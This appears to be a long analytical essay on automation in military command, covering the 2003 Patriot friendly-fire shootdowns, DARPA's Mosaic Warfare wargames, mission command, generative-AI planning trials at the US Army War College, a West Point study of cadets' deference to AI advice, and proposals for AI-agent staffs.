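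During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot's computers misidentified two friendly aircraft and the crews accepted the classifications. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22–23 March 2003. As it began to descend, Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, killing both airmen. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes a launch by the crew but does not specify Patriot's operating mode.

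The RAF's inquiry found several causes. The Army had set the computer's criteria broadly enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from around the world, instead of just those Iraq might have had, and a jet coming in to land met them. The Tornado's IFF had failed, probably through a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. The battery could have tried a second, simpler code that all coalition aircraft used, but its crew had not loaded it. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own.

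The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry found that if this crew had waited, the aircraft's changing path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command nevertheless found no negligence, because the crew had followed existing procedures and rules.

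After that loss, commanders wanted a further check before each shot. According to Hawley, they left Patriot in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone made them ready. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare and did not realise that, because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order would lead them to fire. The first available launcher fired, and the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18. The hit killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

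The military took more than 20 months to release its findings. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported that investigators attributed the shootdown to operators at two batteries. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that soldiers had also broken launch procedures, though the published summary gave no details. Hawley, who studied both incidents for the Army, thinks the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. He is not neutral, since he had warned against the automatic mode in 1992. Both accounts may be right, because soldiers can break a written procedure while following habits learned in training.

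There is good evidence that the training was poor. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of their skills in tracking other aircraft had atrophied. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) reports that an Army board criticised "rote drills" and judged the system too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The Army had also tended to put inexperienced people in key posts. It expected them to overrule a machine it had taught them to trust, and Hawley diagnosed automation bias. He later wrote that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever mode it is in.

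The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic", which would suit heavy missile attacks. Iraq sent only nine ballistic missiles towards the areas that Patriot defended, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot engaged all nine missiles, with eight successes and one probable success. US batteries also hit two friendly aircraft, so two of their eleven engagements, or 18 per cent, were mistakes, though this was only about one mistake for every 20,000 sorties. Had Iraq fired 900 missiles and Patriot made the same two mistakes, they would have been 0.2 per cent of its engagements. When real targets are rare, even a very accurate system can be wrong in a large share of its alarms, so crews have more reason to question it in quiet periods than during a barrage.

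The Board recommended giving operators more control and repairing an IFF system that had performed badly in many exercises. The Air Force had gone further during the war. After the second shootdown, it forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley says this in effect took Patriot out of action, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a unit can get approval. The restriction did no harm because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, but against a better-armed enemy it could have left the defended areas open to attack.

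### Whether the same conditions hold elsewhere

Automatic fire against missiles has been tolerable mainly because the task requires little judgement. A ballistic missile's speed and path differ from those of almost anything else in the sky. The system protects a particular ship or area, so it can ignore objects heading elsewhere, and the crew can limit automatic fire to the period of an attack. Defenders may also die if they hold fire. In terms of the two-player example, the gain from speed is large and the harm from errors is usually small. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons exempts some such defensive systems from its special review.

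Both failures occurred where the machine or its crew had to distinguish between more kinds of object. Eighteen commercial air routes crossed the Gulf and covered at least half of its navigable waters, and Iranian military aircraft sometimes flew these routes and sent civil codes. Over Iraq, friendly aircraft outnumbered the missiles by more than 4,000 to 1. The weapons' defensive purpose did not protect the victims, because the crews believed they were under attack. Fogarty observed that naval weapons can often react faster than sensors can evaluate what they detect, and faster weapons widen that gap.

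The problem has continued with newer equipment. In December 2024 the USS Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 during operations against the Houthis in Yemen. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the loss to "a myriad of issues, some systemic", including the strain of Red Sea deployments on ships' control-room crews.

Attacks on ground targets lack most of the features that make missile defence suitable for automation. A hostile lorry or man has no characteristic speed or path, and the attacker usually chooses when to strike. Even when a target is about to move, the risk of waiting too long is a missed chance to strike, rather than the loss of a ship as in missile defence.

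## The Mosaic Warfare wargames, where people command and machines control

Aegis and Patriot automate the defence of a ship or an area. Mosaic Warfare, a concept that the US research agency DARPA outlined in 2017, would extend machine control to whole campaigns, including attacks. People would decide what a force should do, and software would work out which units should do it and how. Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020) developed the idea in *Mosaic Warfare* and compared it with current methods in three wargames.

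The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, published the study with DARPA sponsorship. Co-author Dan Patt had been deputy director of the DARPA office behind the concept and ran a robotics and AI company. The team therefore had reasons to want the idea to succeed, but the study is candid about the weaknesses of its games and states that it was not intended to prove the concept conclusively.

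### A force in many small pieces

Clark and colleagues call their general approach decision-centric warfare. It combines decision superiority with an effort to make the enemy's decisions slower and worse. They contrast this with attrition, in which a force destroys enemy units until the rest can't fight. Like Boyd, they aim at the enemy's orientation. They expect each side to see the other because sensors have become so common, so they want to keep an enemy who can see US forces from understanding what those forces are about to do.

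Large warships make this difficult. Destroyers carry their own radar, command post and missiles, and they cost so much that the Navy has few of them and must protect each one. The authors would replace a group of three destroyers with a frigate and several uncrewed vessels with only one or two functions each. An enemy could not easily tell which vessel was a sensor, a decoy or a missile launcher, and some could change roles during the operation. Most of the existing force would remain. The small units in the wargames cost about $100 billion, roughly 4 per cent of the procurement spending the authors projected to 2035.

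Dividing a force in this way makes its operations much harder to plan. A staff used to three ships may not keep up with 30 small vessels that can combine in thousands of ways. So Mosaic Warfare needs machine control partly for speed and partly because its designers chose a force too complicated for people to manage unaided.

### Command when the radio fails

*Mosaic Warfare* rejects network-centric warfare because that approach relied on commanders who could see a whole theatre of war and talk to every unit in it. The paper predicts that a capable enemy would jam or destroy those links. It also argues that the Pentagon has struggled to build such networks partly because it settled the chain of command first and then tried to make a network fit. The paper proposes the reverse, which it calls context-centric command, control and communications. Commanders would control whichever units they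 could reach, and software would divide the force among them accordingly.

In their account, centralisation also slows planning. Situations across a theatre vary so much that a senior commander can make little use of automated aids, so decisions are made only as fast as a large staff can work. A local commander has a few related tasks, which give software a narrower problem to solve.

Mission command is the usual answer to lost communications. Clark and colleagues think that, as now practised, it would undermine efforts to gain a decision advantage. A junior commander cut off from headquarters has no planning staff, and might decide badly or fall back on habitual tactics that an enemy can predict. The software would do the planning staff's work, so that a captain with few or no aides could direct drones, missiles and troops and consider plans outside the manuals. The wargames did not test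 how cut-off officers behave. The Army's experience with mission command is more informative on that question.

### From a task to an order

Suppose a commander has to get a convoy past a coast where the enemy has a radar and missile launchers. The command process would run as follows:

1. The commander chooses an overall approach that fits the superior's intent, then enters the tasks, such as "silence the radar by dawn". Each task comes with a location, a priority and an acceptable level of risk. The commander also enters an estimate of the enemy's strength.
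2. The software identifies the units it can communicate with and keeps their number manageable. The commander decides which of them it may use.
3. The software asks each unit what it could contribute. The units return "bids" based on such things as their distance, equipment and condition, much as a ride-hailing service looks for a suitable driver nearby.
4. The software combines the bids into courses of action, simulates them and presents one or more to the commander. Each course of action names the units, tactics and movements for every task.
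5. The commander accepts one, or changes the tasks and limits and runs the software again.
6. Staff officers send out the orders, although the software might later do this itself. Units that lose contact predict what the others are doing and carry on. They report when they finish or when something happens that the commander asked to hear about.

In the Mosaic system, the commander decides what to do and the software proposes how to do it, whereas mission command leaves the job of working out how to a subordinate officer. A junior officer using the system would gain something like a staff and might command a more varied force, but would get less practice devising plans.

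The wargames also barred players from writing their own plans. A player who disliked all the software's proposals had to change the task and run the software again. The designers wanted to stop players from returning to familiar tactics, but the same rule would constrain an officer who knew something the software did not. For example, a captain who learned that fishing boats left harbour at dawn could change the time of the attack but could not design a different one.

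Formally, the commander who accepts the course of action keeps lethal authority. But in the games, each course of action covered all of a team's tasks for a turn representing two to six hours of fighting, so one acceptance could authorise many attacks. This resembles the bundled approvals that Hill and Gerras predicted. The authors also expect units to "operate autonomously once tasked", which leaves open whether a person would confirm each shot.

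They accept that human review limits how many tasks one commander can manage. It also takes time, during which units may move away, lose contact or be destroyed. Their solution is for commanders to examine the software's proposals closely at first and perhaps accept them more readily as it builds up a good record. They do not propose a machine that chooses its own tasks and approves its own plans.

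### Three games set in 2035

The wargames tested whether commanders would trust the software and whether a Mosaic force would be more complex, act in more places at once, decide faster and follow its commander's strategy more closely.

In the first game, a US force evacuated civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo and supported the Congolese government against an enemy with great-power backing. The second, in which a regional power was attacking US allies, included a hostage rescue and a search for nuclear material. In the third and hardest, US forces had to weaken a network of radars, air defences and missiles in Tanzania and Kenya during a wider war in the Indian Ocean.

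Two US teams played each scenario separately. The Traditional team planned as a present-day staff does, using forces the Pentagon was already intending to buy. The Mosaic team had a command cell, which set the strategy, and three planning cells, each with a third of the small units and a copy of the control software. The two teams' forces were about equal in overall capability.

Each team played against a scripted enemy instead of a live opponent. The referees could alter the script in response to the players, and a mathematical model with no element of chance determined the result of each turn. Enemy jamming affected communications, but the authors assumed that engineers had solved the problems of supplying scattered units, linking incompatible radios, and building autonomous vehicles and the AI control system.

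### Planning delay and simultaneous actions

The Mosaic planning cells issued orders sooner than the Traditional team, and their planning times varied less. The Mosaic players regarded the software's proposals as "85 percent solutions" and spent their time adjusting them, while the Traditional team had to assign units and work out tactics from scratch. According to the study, the Traditional team might have planned faster with a tool that predicted how a plan would perform, but it would still have had to build each plan by hand.

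The Mosaic team also carried out more independent actions per turn than the Traditional team in the second and third games. Its three cells together had more people, so they might have planned more actions even without the software. But the study acknowledges that the smaller team may have benefited from having fewer people to coordinate.

The gap narrowed in the third game. Returning players on the Traditional team assumed that their crewed units would use mission command, which let them focus on the overall plan. As losses mounted, the players had to attend to tactics again and slowed down. They spent so long planning the fifth turn that they had no time left for the sixth.

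Leaving the details to subordinate officers also made a team faster, which makes this the most interesting result for the argument that speed forces delegation to machines. But those officers were imaginary, and the players assumed that they would act sensibly without detailed orders, just as the authors assumed that a control system would work. The game therefore cannot show which kind of delegation would do better in battle.

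### Complexity, overmatch and losses

The complexity score for a group of units was the natural logarithm of the number of kill chains the group could form from its sensors, command posts and weapons. In an invented example, three ships that can all work together, each with one sensor, one command post and one weapon, can form 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 chains and score 3.3. A force divided into ten sensors, three command posts and ten weapons can form 300 chains and scores 5.7. In the third game, at least three-quarters of the Mosaic groups scored higher than three-quarters of the traditional ones.

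A force gets a higher score when it is split into more pieces, whether or not this confuses the enemy. Because the enemy was scripted, the games could not show whether complexity made an opponent's decisions slower or worse. The referees sometimes changed the script in response to the Mosaic team, but the authors say complexity wasn't necessarily the reason. The games therefore did not test half the purpose of decision-centric warfare, which is to disrupt the enemy's decisions.

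Overmatch is the ratio of one side's fighting effectiveness to the other's in an engagement. In the third game, the Mosaic team first accepted low overmatch so that it could attack in many places at once. It lost many units, mostly small or uncrewed ones. It then concentrated on the main missile sites with higher overmatch, and finally returned to making many riskier attacks to keep the enemy from recovering.

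The Traditional team also began with simultaneous attacks, but it had fewer units and each loss weakened it more. It had to switch to attacking objectives one at a time and was still trying to destroy missile launchers in the third and final phase. The Mosaic team achieved its objectives in two phases. It lost more units than the Traditional team, but they cost less than a third as much.

Much of this success may have come from having many cheap units. The Mosaic team differed in both its forces and its way of planning, so its victory could not show how much each contributed. Separating the two effects would have required two more teams, one with traditional forces and the control software, and one with Mosaic forces and an ordinary staff.

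### A stand-in for the AI

The control software used in the games was far simpler than the system it represented. OR/MS Today's *Mosaic wargame series* (2019), which the study team wrote for operations researchers while the series was still running, describes the "Controller" as "not a true AI, but rather a heuristic", meaning a set of practical rules that finds a usable answer without guaranteeing the best one. The designers first tried to calculate the best assignment of units mathematically, but quickly gave up. The heuristic they used instead scored units by how well they met the player's preferences and always returned a workable plan.

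The Controller estimated fighting effectiveness with Lanchester's equations, a classic model of attrition. In the best-known version, if blue has B units and red has R, blue loses units at a rate of rR and red at a rate of bB, where r and b measure how quickly each side's units destroy the other's. As a result, bB² − rR² stays constant. If 10 blue units meet 6 equally good red ones, blue wins with √(100 − 36) = 8 left. These basic equations do not represent surprise or confusion, the effects that Mosaic Warfare relies on.

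The referees' calculations used the same basic ideas as the Controller's, but with the true situation instead of the players' estimates. The Mosaic team therefore had software suited to the kind of battle the referees would calculate, an advantage it would not have in a real war.

The rules also rewarded speed directly. According to OR/MS Today, teams were penalised for the time they took to choose a course of action, in some cases by a cut of as much as 40 per cent in their units' effectiveness. In a few cases, a larger and better force lost because of the penalty. A 40 per cent cut would reduce a force 1.3 times as strong as its enemy to 0.78 times as strong. The designers may have changed the penalty before the third game, but any game with such a rule builds in an advantage for the faster side, so its results cannot be evidence that the advantage exists.

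The players accepted the Controller quickly, which surprised its designers, who had made contingency plans before the first game in case the players revolted against it. Some players even credited it with features it did not have. Clark and colleagues present the quick acceptance as support for their hypothesis that commanders can come to trust such a system. They note that players built up an understanding of it by changing their inputs and seeing how the proposals changed.

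But they also report that players tended to accept the proposed forces and tactics "without significant question or analysis". Players relied on a single score for each option even though it wasn't a true measure of the force's capability. This looks much like automation bias, though players in a simplified game had little to analyse and nobody's life was at stake. Some did ask how an unusual plan would work, which units it depended on and which communications it needed, but the Controller could not explain its plans in that detail.

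The designers wrote in 2019 that they were trying to discover what a good controller would need, rather than to build a perfect one. The games served that purpose well, since the players' questions amount to a list of requirements. But the games are weak tests of whether machine control wins wars, because the designers had to assume a working control system to play them.

### Options, and tests with working software

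Clark and Patt continued the work at the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank. Their March 2021 report puts less weight on speed for its own sake and more on "optionality", which means keeping more courses of action open than the enemy has. Planners ordinarily pick the option most likely to succeed and commit forces to it early. Clark and Patt wanted software to assess options quickly so that commanders could delay choices that would limit them later.

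The same report proposes that, when communications fail, command should pass to the qualified person with the most connections to other units. It also warns that an enemy could exploit unsupervised learning by letting a few weak attacks succeed, so that the software learned to repeat a tactic that would fail in a serious fight. Hudson Institute's *Advancing Decision-Centric Warfare*, published later in 2021, focuses on combining existing weapons in new ways and on the Pentagon budget rules that hinder this.

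In *The Emergence of Decision-Centric Warfare*, a paper for a symposium in Japan in December 2021, Clark criticised joint all-domain command and control for concentrating on communications. He argued that connecting more units gives commanders more possible plans, but that their staffs can't review them quickly enough. He now presented machine control as supporting mission command, because it would help isolated junior officers improvise. He also cited the wargames as evidence of faster decisions. He wrote that the technology was emerging in programmes for single missions such as air combat and missile defence. It had yet to manage a whole force across several missions against an enemy trying to mislead it.

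An article in War on the Rocks called Mosaic warfare "a viable way ahead" after a separate series of wargames by DARPA, Marine Corps University and an Army Reserve command, though DARPA was again assessing its own idea. *Findings on Mosaic Warfare from a Colonel Blotto Game* (Grana, Lamb and O'Donoughue, 2021) used a standard game-theory problem in which two players divide their forces among several battlefields, and recommended more complex games with realistic kill chains and limited supplies of missiles. RAND's *Acquiring a Mosaic Force*, based on a game about Pentagon procurement, concluded that buying an entire Mosaic force would probably take too long for the military to adapt the force during operations, as the concept requires.

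Armed forces have adopted parts of the idea. In a slide presentation, Timothy Walton of the Hudson Institute pointed to similar thinking in the US services' concepts and to pilot schemes in the 2022 defence authorisation act for combining forces in the field. These changes to organisation and funding do not test whether software can control a force.

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) reports that the US Army has tried generative AI in planning events and command exercises for several years, but describes its true effect on human thinking and decisions as unexplored. Those tools are largely language models, whereas the Mosaic controller was meant to assign units to tasks and simulate the outcome. The Air Force's DASH experiments are more relevant to the planning claims because they compared working software with officers.

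## Mission command and the initiative of junior officers in the US Army

When communications were slow or broken, armies let captains decide for themselves long before anyone proposed planning software for the cut-off captains of the Mosaic concept. Mission command gains speed because officers don't have to wait for permission. Machine decision-making also gains speed, but it gives machines the authority that mission command gives junior officers.

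The 2019 doctrine that US Army writers cite describes mission command as an approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation" (quoted in Matei and Reed, 2025, *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*). *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (Jensen and Kwon, 2025) lists its elements as competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission-type orders (which leave the method open), disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Disciplined initiative means acting without new orders when the old ones no longer fit, while staying within the commander's intent. For example, a captain sent to secure a bridge for a relief column might find it destroyed and look for another crossing. Chasing the retreating enemy along the bank would also take initiative, but it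 would not be disciplined, because the column still couldn't cross.

Software is only one possible reason a lieutenant today might have little freedom. The words "appropriate to the situation" let commanders keep decisions for themselves, and the Army struggled to practise mission command before generative AI existed. Jensen and Kwon trace the revival of mission command to 2012, after centralised control had failed to keep pace with events in Iraq and Afghanistan, and add that early critics blamed bureaucratic training at home bases for holding it back.

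Better machines threaten junior officers' freedom to decide because they can make asking permission faster than deciding alone. Suppose a lieutenant's request spends five minutes at each of three headquarters on its way up, and the answer takes five minutes to come back. Permission takes 20 minutes, while deciding alone takes three. Now suppose a new network sends the request straight to the top headquarters, where software prepares an answer within a minute. An army that valued local decisions only for their speed would no longer have a reason to leave this one to the lieutenant. It would need other reasons, such as the lieutenant's knowledge of the ground or the likelihood that the enemy will jam the network.

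### Headquarters that can see the platoon

The Army is building such a network. Next Generation Command and Control, its main programme for replacing its command systems, puts data on the enemy, movement, ammunition and supplies into one shared layer. Staffs would no longer copy it by hand from one system to another, and commanders at every level could draw on it at once. Matei and Reed report that the programme sped up communications and improved decisions in Project Convergence Capstone 5, an Army experiment, but they give no figures. Testing its effect on mission command would also require counting how often senior officers overruled junior ones.

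Matei and Reed themselves warn that full visibility can tempt senior leaders "to hover over every tactical decision". A general who can watch a platoon's drone video will notice when the lieutenant hesitates, and may call to say which way to go. Even if the general is right, a lieutenant who has had several such calls learns to wait for the next one, and will still be waiting when the enemy jams the radio. An army that prefers centralised command, as China's does, loses less by working this way.

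As a remedy, Matei and Reed propose an uneven flow of information. Units in the field would send large amounts of data upward, and software would condense it so that only short guidance and relevant facts came back. They cite research on information overload, in which decisions improve with more information up to a point and then get worse. This is a good reason to send the lieutenant less information, but it does not restrain the general, who would still receive the fuller picture that makes meddling possible. Restraining the general would take a rule or a habit, such as a commander's promise to stay silent unless a unit is about to break the stated intent.

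### Options that arrive ready-made

Software can also take over part of a junior officer's decision without a senior officer intervening. Jensen and Major General Kwon of the Army's headquarters staff imagine an infantry company fighting in the Indo-Pacific in 2028. Algorithms assess the terrain, the state of the unit, doctrine and past battles, then suggest several places where each platoon leader could engage the enemy. The platoon leaders refine these suggestions and issue orders.

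In the story this works well, and the lieutenants formally decide. But a lieutenant with three good-looking options and two minutes to choose will probably pick one of them. Those options are unlikely to include a dry stream bed that would hide the whole platoon but isn't on the map. A lieutenant who had walked the ground first might have found it.

The nearest evidence comes from the US Army War College, though the players there were staff officers and strategists, not lieutenants. In late May 2025 the college added Donovan, a generative AI system from Scale AI, to a week-long classified wargame with staff officers from the theatre army for North America, the Army's headquarters for that region. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) reports three failings. When players asked how long a movement would take, Donovan produced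 a plausible figure instead of calculating one. It could not reason reliably about geography, which made its movement tables worse. It also lost track of earlier exchanges unless a user managed its memory.

These are serious faults in a planning tool, since a column that arrives six hours late can ruin a plan. Engineers can fix them, for example by connecting the model to a calculator and a mapping program. Wilcox and Pfaff blame procurement for the lack of progress, because the Pentagon programme that paid for the Donovan licences did not allow the government to fund changes.

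In a second game, on 18 July 2025, the players were more at fault. Wilcox and Metcalf describe a team in a course for theatre army staff that used Donovan running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The organisers discouraged the team from using it at first, but once they allowed it, the players immediately asked it for a solution. Its plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and half an hour into play the team realised it could not work. One member still defended it: "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost the game because it was slow to change its plan.

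This is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or idea. Far stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o and might not have made that mistake, but players can anchor on a strong model's output too. A better model would also give them less practice at catching its errors.

Wilcox and Metcalf draw a bolder conclusion from an exercise on 1 July 2025, in which student strategists used Donovan while drafting a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. The students never mentioned Taiwan, and it was also missing from Donovan's output. For Wilcox and Metcalf, this illustrates that generative AI cannot reason about situations without precedent. The exercise doesn't support that conclusion, because Taiwan is hardly an unprecedented issue between the United States and China, and the students missed it too. The episode suggests instead that software may fail to correct a group's oversights.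 The students did not simply copy Donovan, since their final proposal was much less aggressive than its first one.

All of this evidence comes from a few games without comparison teams, and Wilcox and Metcalf call it anecdotal. A proper test would give many teams the same problem and vary only whether they saw the machine's plan before or after making their own.

### Learning to judge

Wilcox and Metcalf also fear a slower effect. Officers build judgment over a career by working through problems, and Wilcox and Metcalf argue that routinely leaving this work to a machine will weaken it. Wilcox and Pfaff make a related point, citing General Eisenhower's remark that plans are useless but planning is indispensable. Staff officers who have argued over a plan know why it sends the tanks north and can tell when that reason no longer applies, but officers who received the plan from a machine may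 not know the reason.

A lieutenant who approved 200 software recommendations without having to work one out would miss early practice in making decisions. If a jammed network then cut off the software, the lieutenant would have to make such decisions unaided for the first time on the job. Mission command depends on competence, so a commander would have good reason to give such an officer less freedom.

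Officers can still learn from approving a model's recommendations if they form their own answer first and then compare the two. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend this order, and advise planners to stop using the model whenever they no longer understand the plan. They also recommend that officers break the models in training, so that they see how the models fail before relying on them.

Some teachers report that skills improve with AI rather than decay. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a wargame at the Army's Command and General Staff College in November 2025 in which AI sped up the work and led novice planners to apply doctrine more deeply. The college has led the Army's use of AI in military education, so it has a stake in the outcome. Novices may also apply doctrine well while software can recite it for them, then forget it afterwards. Only a later test without the software would show whether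 they had learned it.

Another use carries less risk of dependence because officers still have to make the decisions themselves. *Designing A Generative AI Platform For Tactical Training Of Junior Officers* proposes using language models to run tactical decision games, short exercises in which an officer faces a situation and has to decide what to do. Instructors have time for only a few of these games and tend to reuse scenarios, while software could generate many.

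### West Point cadets and machine advice

Each of these dangers would be worse if young officers readily deferred to machines. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) tested whether cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, do so. They invited 529 cadets in a compulsory course, and 236 completed the survey in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from an earlier nine-country survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

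Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, judging by the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips, and its tail. After five practice rounds, participants completed ten trials, each with a limit of seven or ten seconds. They gave an answer, then usually received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, and participants learned whether the adviser had undergone extensive testing or was still in training. The researchers made some of the advice wrong. Their main comparison uses the five easier trials, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

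| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Year of survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to follow wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when AI advice was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

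The switching percentages are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. The last row covers only wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI. By that measure, the cadets followed wrong advice about one time in twelve, and the public nearly one time in five.

The cadets also rightly paid more attention to advisers that had been tested extensively, changing their answers almost twice as often in response to them. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made little difference. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training in decision-making and AI may explain the results, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

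Other explanations are possible. The public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot and seen it make mistakes. The public's practice score of 52 per cent was also about what guessing between two answers would produce, and a person who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores reduces this problem but may not remove it.

Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups often rejected correct advice, a tendency they call algorithm aversion. Their numbers don't support this well. With 236 cadets doing five easier trials each, and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there should have been about 524 such trials. The study counts 516, too close to that total for it to have excluded the trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. It therefore seems to have counted cadets as rejecting correct advice when they gave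 the right answer, heard the AI agree and kept their answer. Real distrust could be much rarer than 44 per cent.

Their historical example of aversion is also wrong. They write that Aegis identified Iran Air Flight 655 as an airliner and that the crew of the Vincennes rejected that identification, but Aegis could not tell an airliner from a fighter.

The finding on wrong advice is still encouraging, because it suggests that automation bias varies between groups and that training might reduce it. It is less certain how far the finding applies in the field. Participants always answered before they saw the advice, which is the safeguard that Wilcox and Metcalf recommend, but many military systems show the officer a marked target or a finished plan first. The experiment also did not cover the effects of years of reliable advice, or the errors people make when a machine fails to raise an alarm.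 An earlier review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Cadets who resist wrong advice from an unfamiliar system in a 12-minute survey may therefore still stop checking a system, once they are captains, if it has been reliable for a year.

### A large staff's analysis for a small unit

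The opposing case is that software can strengthen initiative by giving small units capabilities that only a large headquarters used to have. A platoon leader has no intelligence section or supply planners. Matei and Reed give the example of a Ukrainian intelligence officer near Bakhmut whose screen shows only the threats that matter to him. After software searches large amounts of drone video and alerts him to a suspected armoured column, he requests a strike without studying the full video or waiting for a layered report.

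In this scene a junior officer decides faster and closer to the fighting, as mission command intends. But he requests lethal force based on heat signatures and the software's guess that the site is an artillery staging point. The uncluttered screen helps him decide quickly, but it also hides whatever the software left out. Whether he has gained authority or merely passed on the software's conclusion depends on whether he had the access and time to open the video.

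Software that relies on a distant data centre stops working when a unit loses radio contact, which is when the lieutenant most needs help. A smaller model on a vehicle's own computer would keep working, but its information would become more outdated every hour.

In Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* (2025), Benjamin Jensen, a reserve officer and co-author of the 2028 scenario, argues that staffs have grown so large that coordination threatens mission command. Survival is another motive for shrinking headquarters, alongside speed, because large command posts give off radio signals that an enemy can use to target them with artillery and drones, as happened to Russian headquarters in Ukraine.

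*Rethink Napoleonic Staff* (Jensen and Strohmeyer, 2025) proposes three replacements for the present staff, whose separate sections for personnel, intelligence, operations and so on date from Napoleon's time. Each relies on AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps without a prompt for each one. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published the study.

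| Design | What the agents do | What people do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networked | Each staff section has an agent, and the agents pass work to one another | Small teams of specialists review the agents' work | A broken link between agents disrupts the rest |
| Relational | Rival groups of agents each produce a complete plan | A commander or a few officers compare the plans and choose | Everything depends on a few highly skilled people, whom an enemy could target |
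| Adaptive | A planning agent drafts options and operations agents keep correcting them as conditions change | A small staff steers the planning, and the commander decides | Officers must keep up with plans that never stop changing |

In the study's example, a commander wants to defend a ridge and a river. A Relational staff might ask one group of agents for a defence in depth and another for an early artillery attack, then compare the results. An Adaptive staff would work with its planning agent to develop a plan based on past battles, while other agents adjusted the plan to fit supplies and the enemy's likely routes.

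ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude ranked the Adaptive design first after the researchers repeatedly asked them how each design would cope with a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, a missile bombardment and a landing. Experienced officers helped to develop and criticise the designs in three workshops. Jensen and Strohmeyer report that smaller staffs "consistently generated more viable options faster" than large ones, but the evaluation they describe relied on the models' assessments of written designs. The models' answers often relied on the assumption that the agents would spot enemy movements or reassign forces correctly, which a test would need to check. The agreement between the three models adds little evidence because they were trained on much the same writing, which usually describes feedback and adaptation favourably.

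The study's backing matters too. In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, which summarizes the project, Jensen and Strohmeyer acknowledge support from the Pentagon's digital and AI office and list Strohmeyer's employer as Scale AI, the maker of Donovan. They do present the designs as a start and ask for several years of wargames to test competing staff designs against the same scenarios.

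Any such trial should also assess the effect on officers. Jensen and Strohmeyer want people who can audit the agents and take over when the network fails. Captains and majors now learn to plan partly by serving on staffs, so a smaller staff would train fewer planners even though it would need better ones. Jensen proposes education, including classes in which officers build agents themselves. He warns that untrained users tend to let a model replace critical thinking, which is close to what happened in the War College's July game.

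### What slowed a brigade of the 82nd Airborne

These proposals assume that the software will work together, but the 1st Brigade Combat Team of the 82nd Airborne Division spent months trying to make it do so, before and during its deployment for Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. A soldier in the brigade described the effort in War on the Rocks.

In the brigade's old kill chain, junior paratroopers, most with less than a year's experience of the work, watched drone video and wrote the positions of possible targets in notebooks. They then read these out by radio, and the message passed through several command posts before it reached a gun crew. The brigade tried sending requests straight to the firing units, but this overloaded the people at the receiving end, who still wrote down spoken requests.

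The brigade then spent about 3,500 soldier-hours connecting its drones, cloud services, targeting software and fire-control systems. Video and target data reached the cloud, but operators had to check and correct the data and then pass it to the fire-control systems by hand. The brigade also linked some of its equipment to Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting software, but most of its sensors and digital systems remained unconnected. According to the author, the process was still too slow for combat.

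The delay the author describes arose mostly because people had to carry data between machines that could not exchange it. Removing that delay did not require giving a machine lethal authority. The author wants software to recognise targets and pair them with weapons while trained operators stay responsible for lethal decisions. Paratroopers who no longer copied grid references would have more time to consider whether the vehicle in the video was hostile.

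In this account, soldiers had ideas for connecting their equipment, but other headquarters controlled the money and the approvals, and even a minor change in how data travelled took weeks to arrange. The author would let brabade commanders approve purchases of up to $50,000 and technical service contracts of up to $100,000, and division commanders approve connections between systems. This would extend mission command from tactics to software. The author accepts that the existing controls protect networks from attack and reduce targeting errors, so faster approval would increase both risks.

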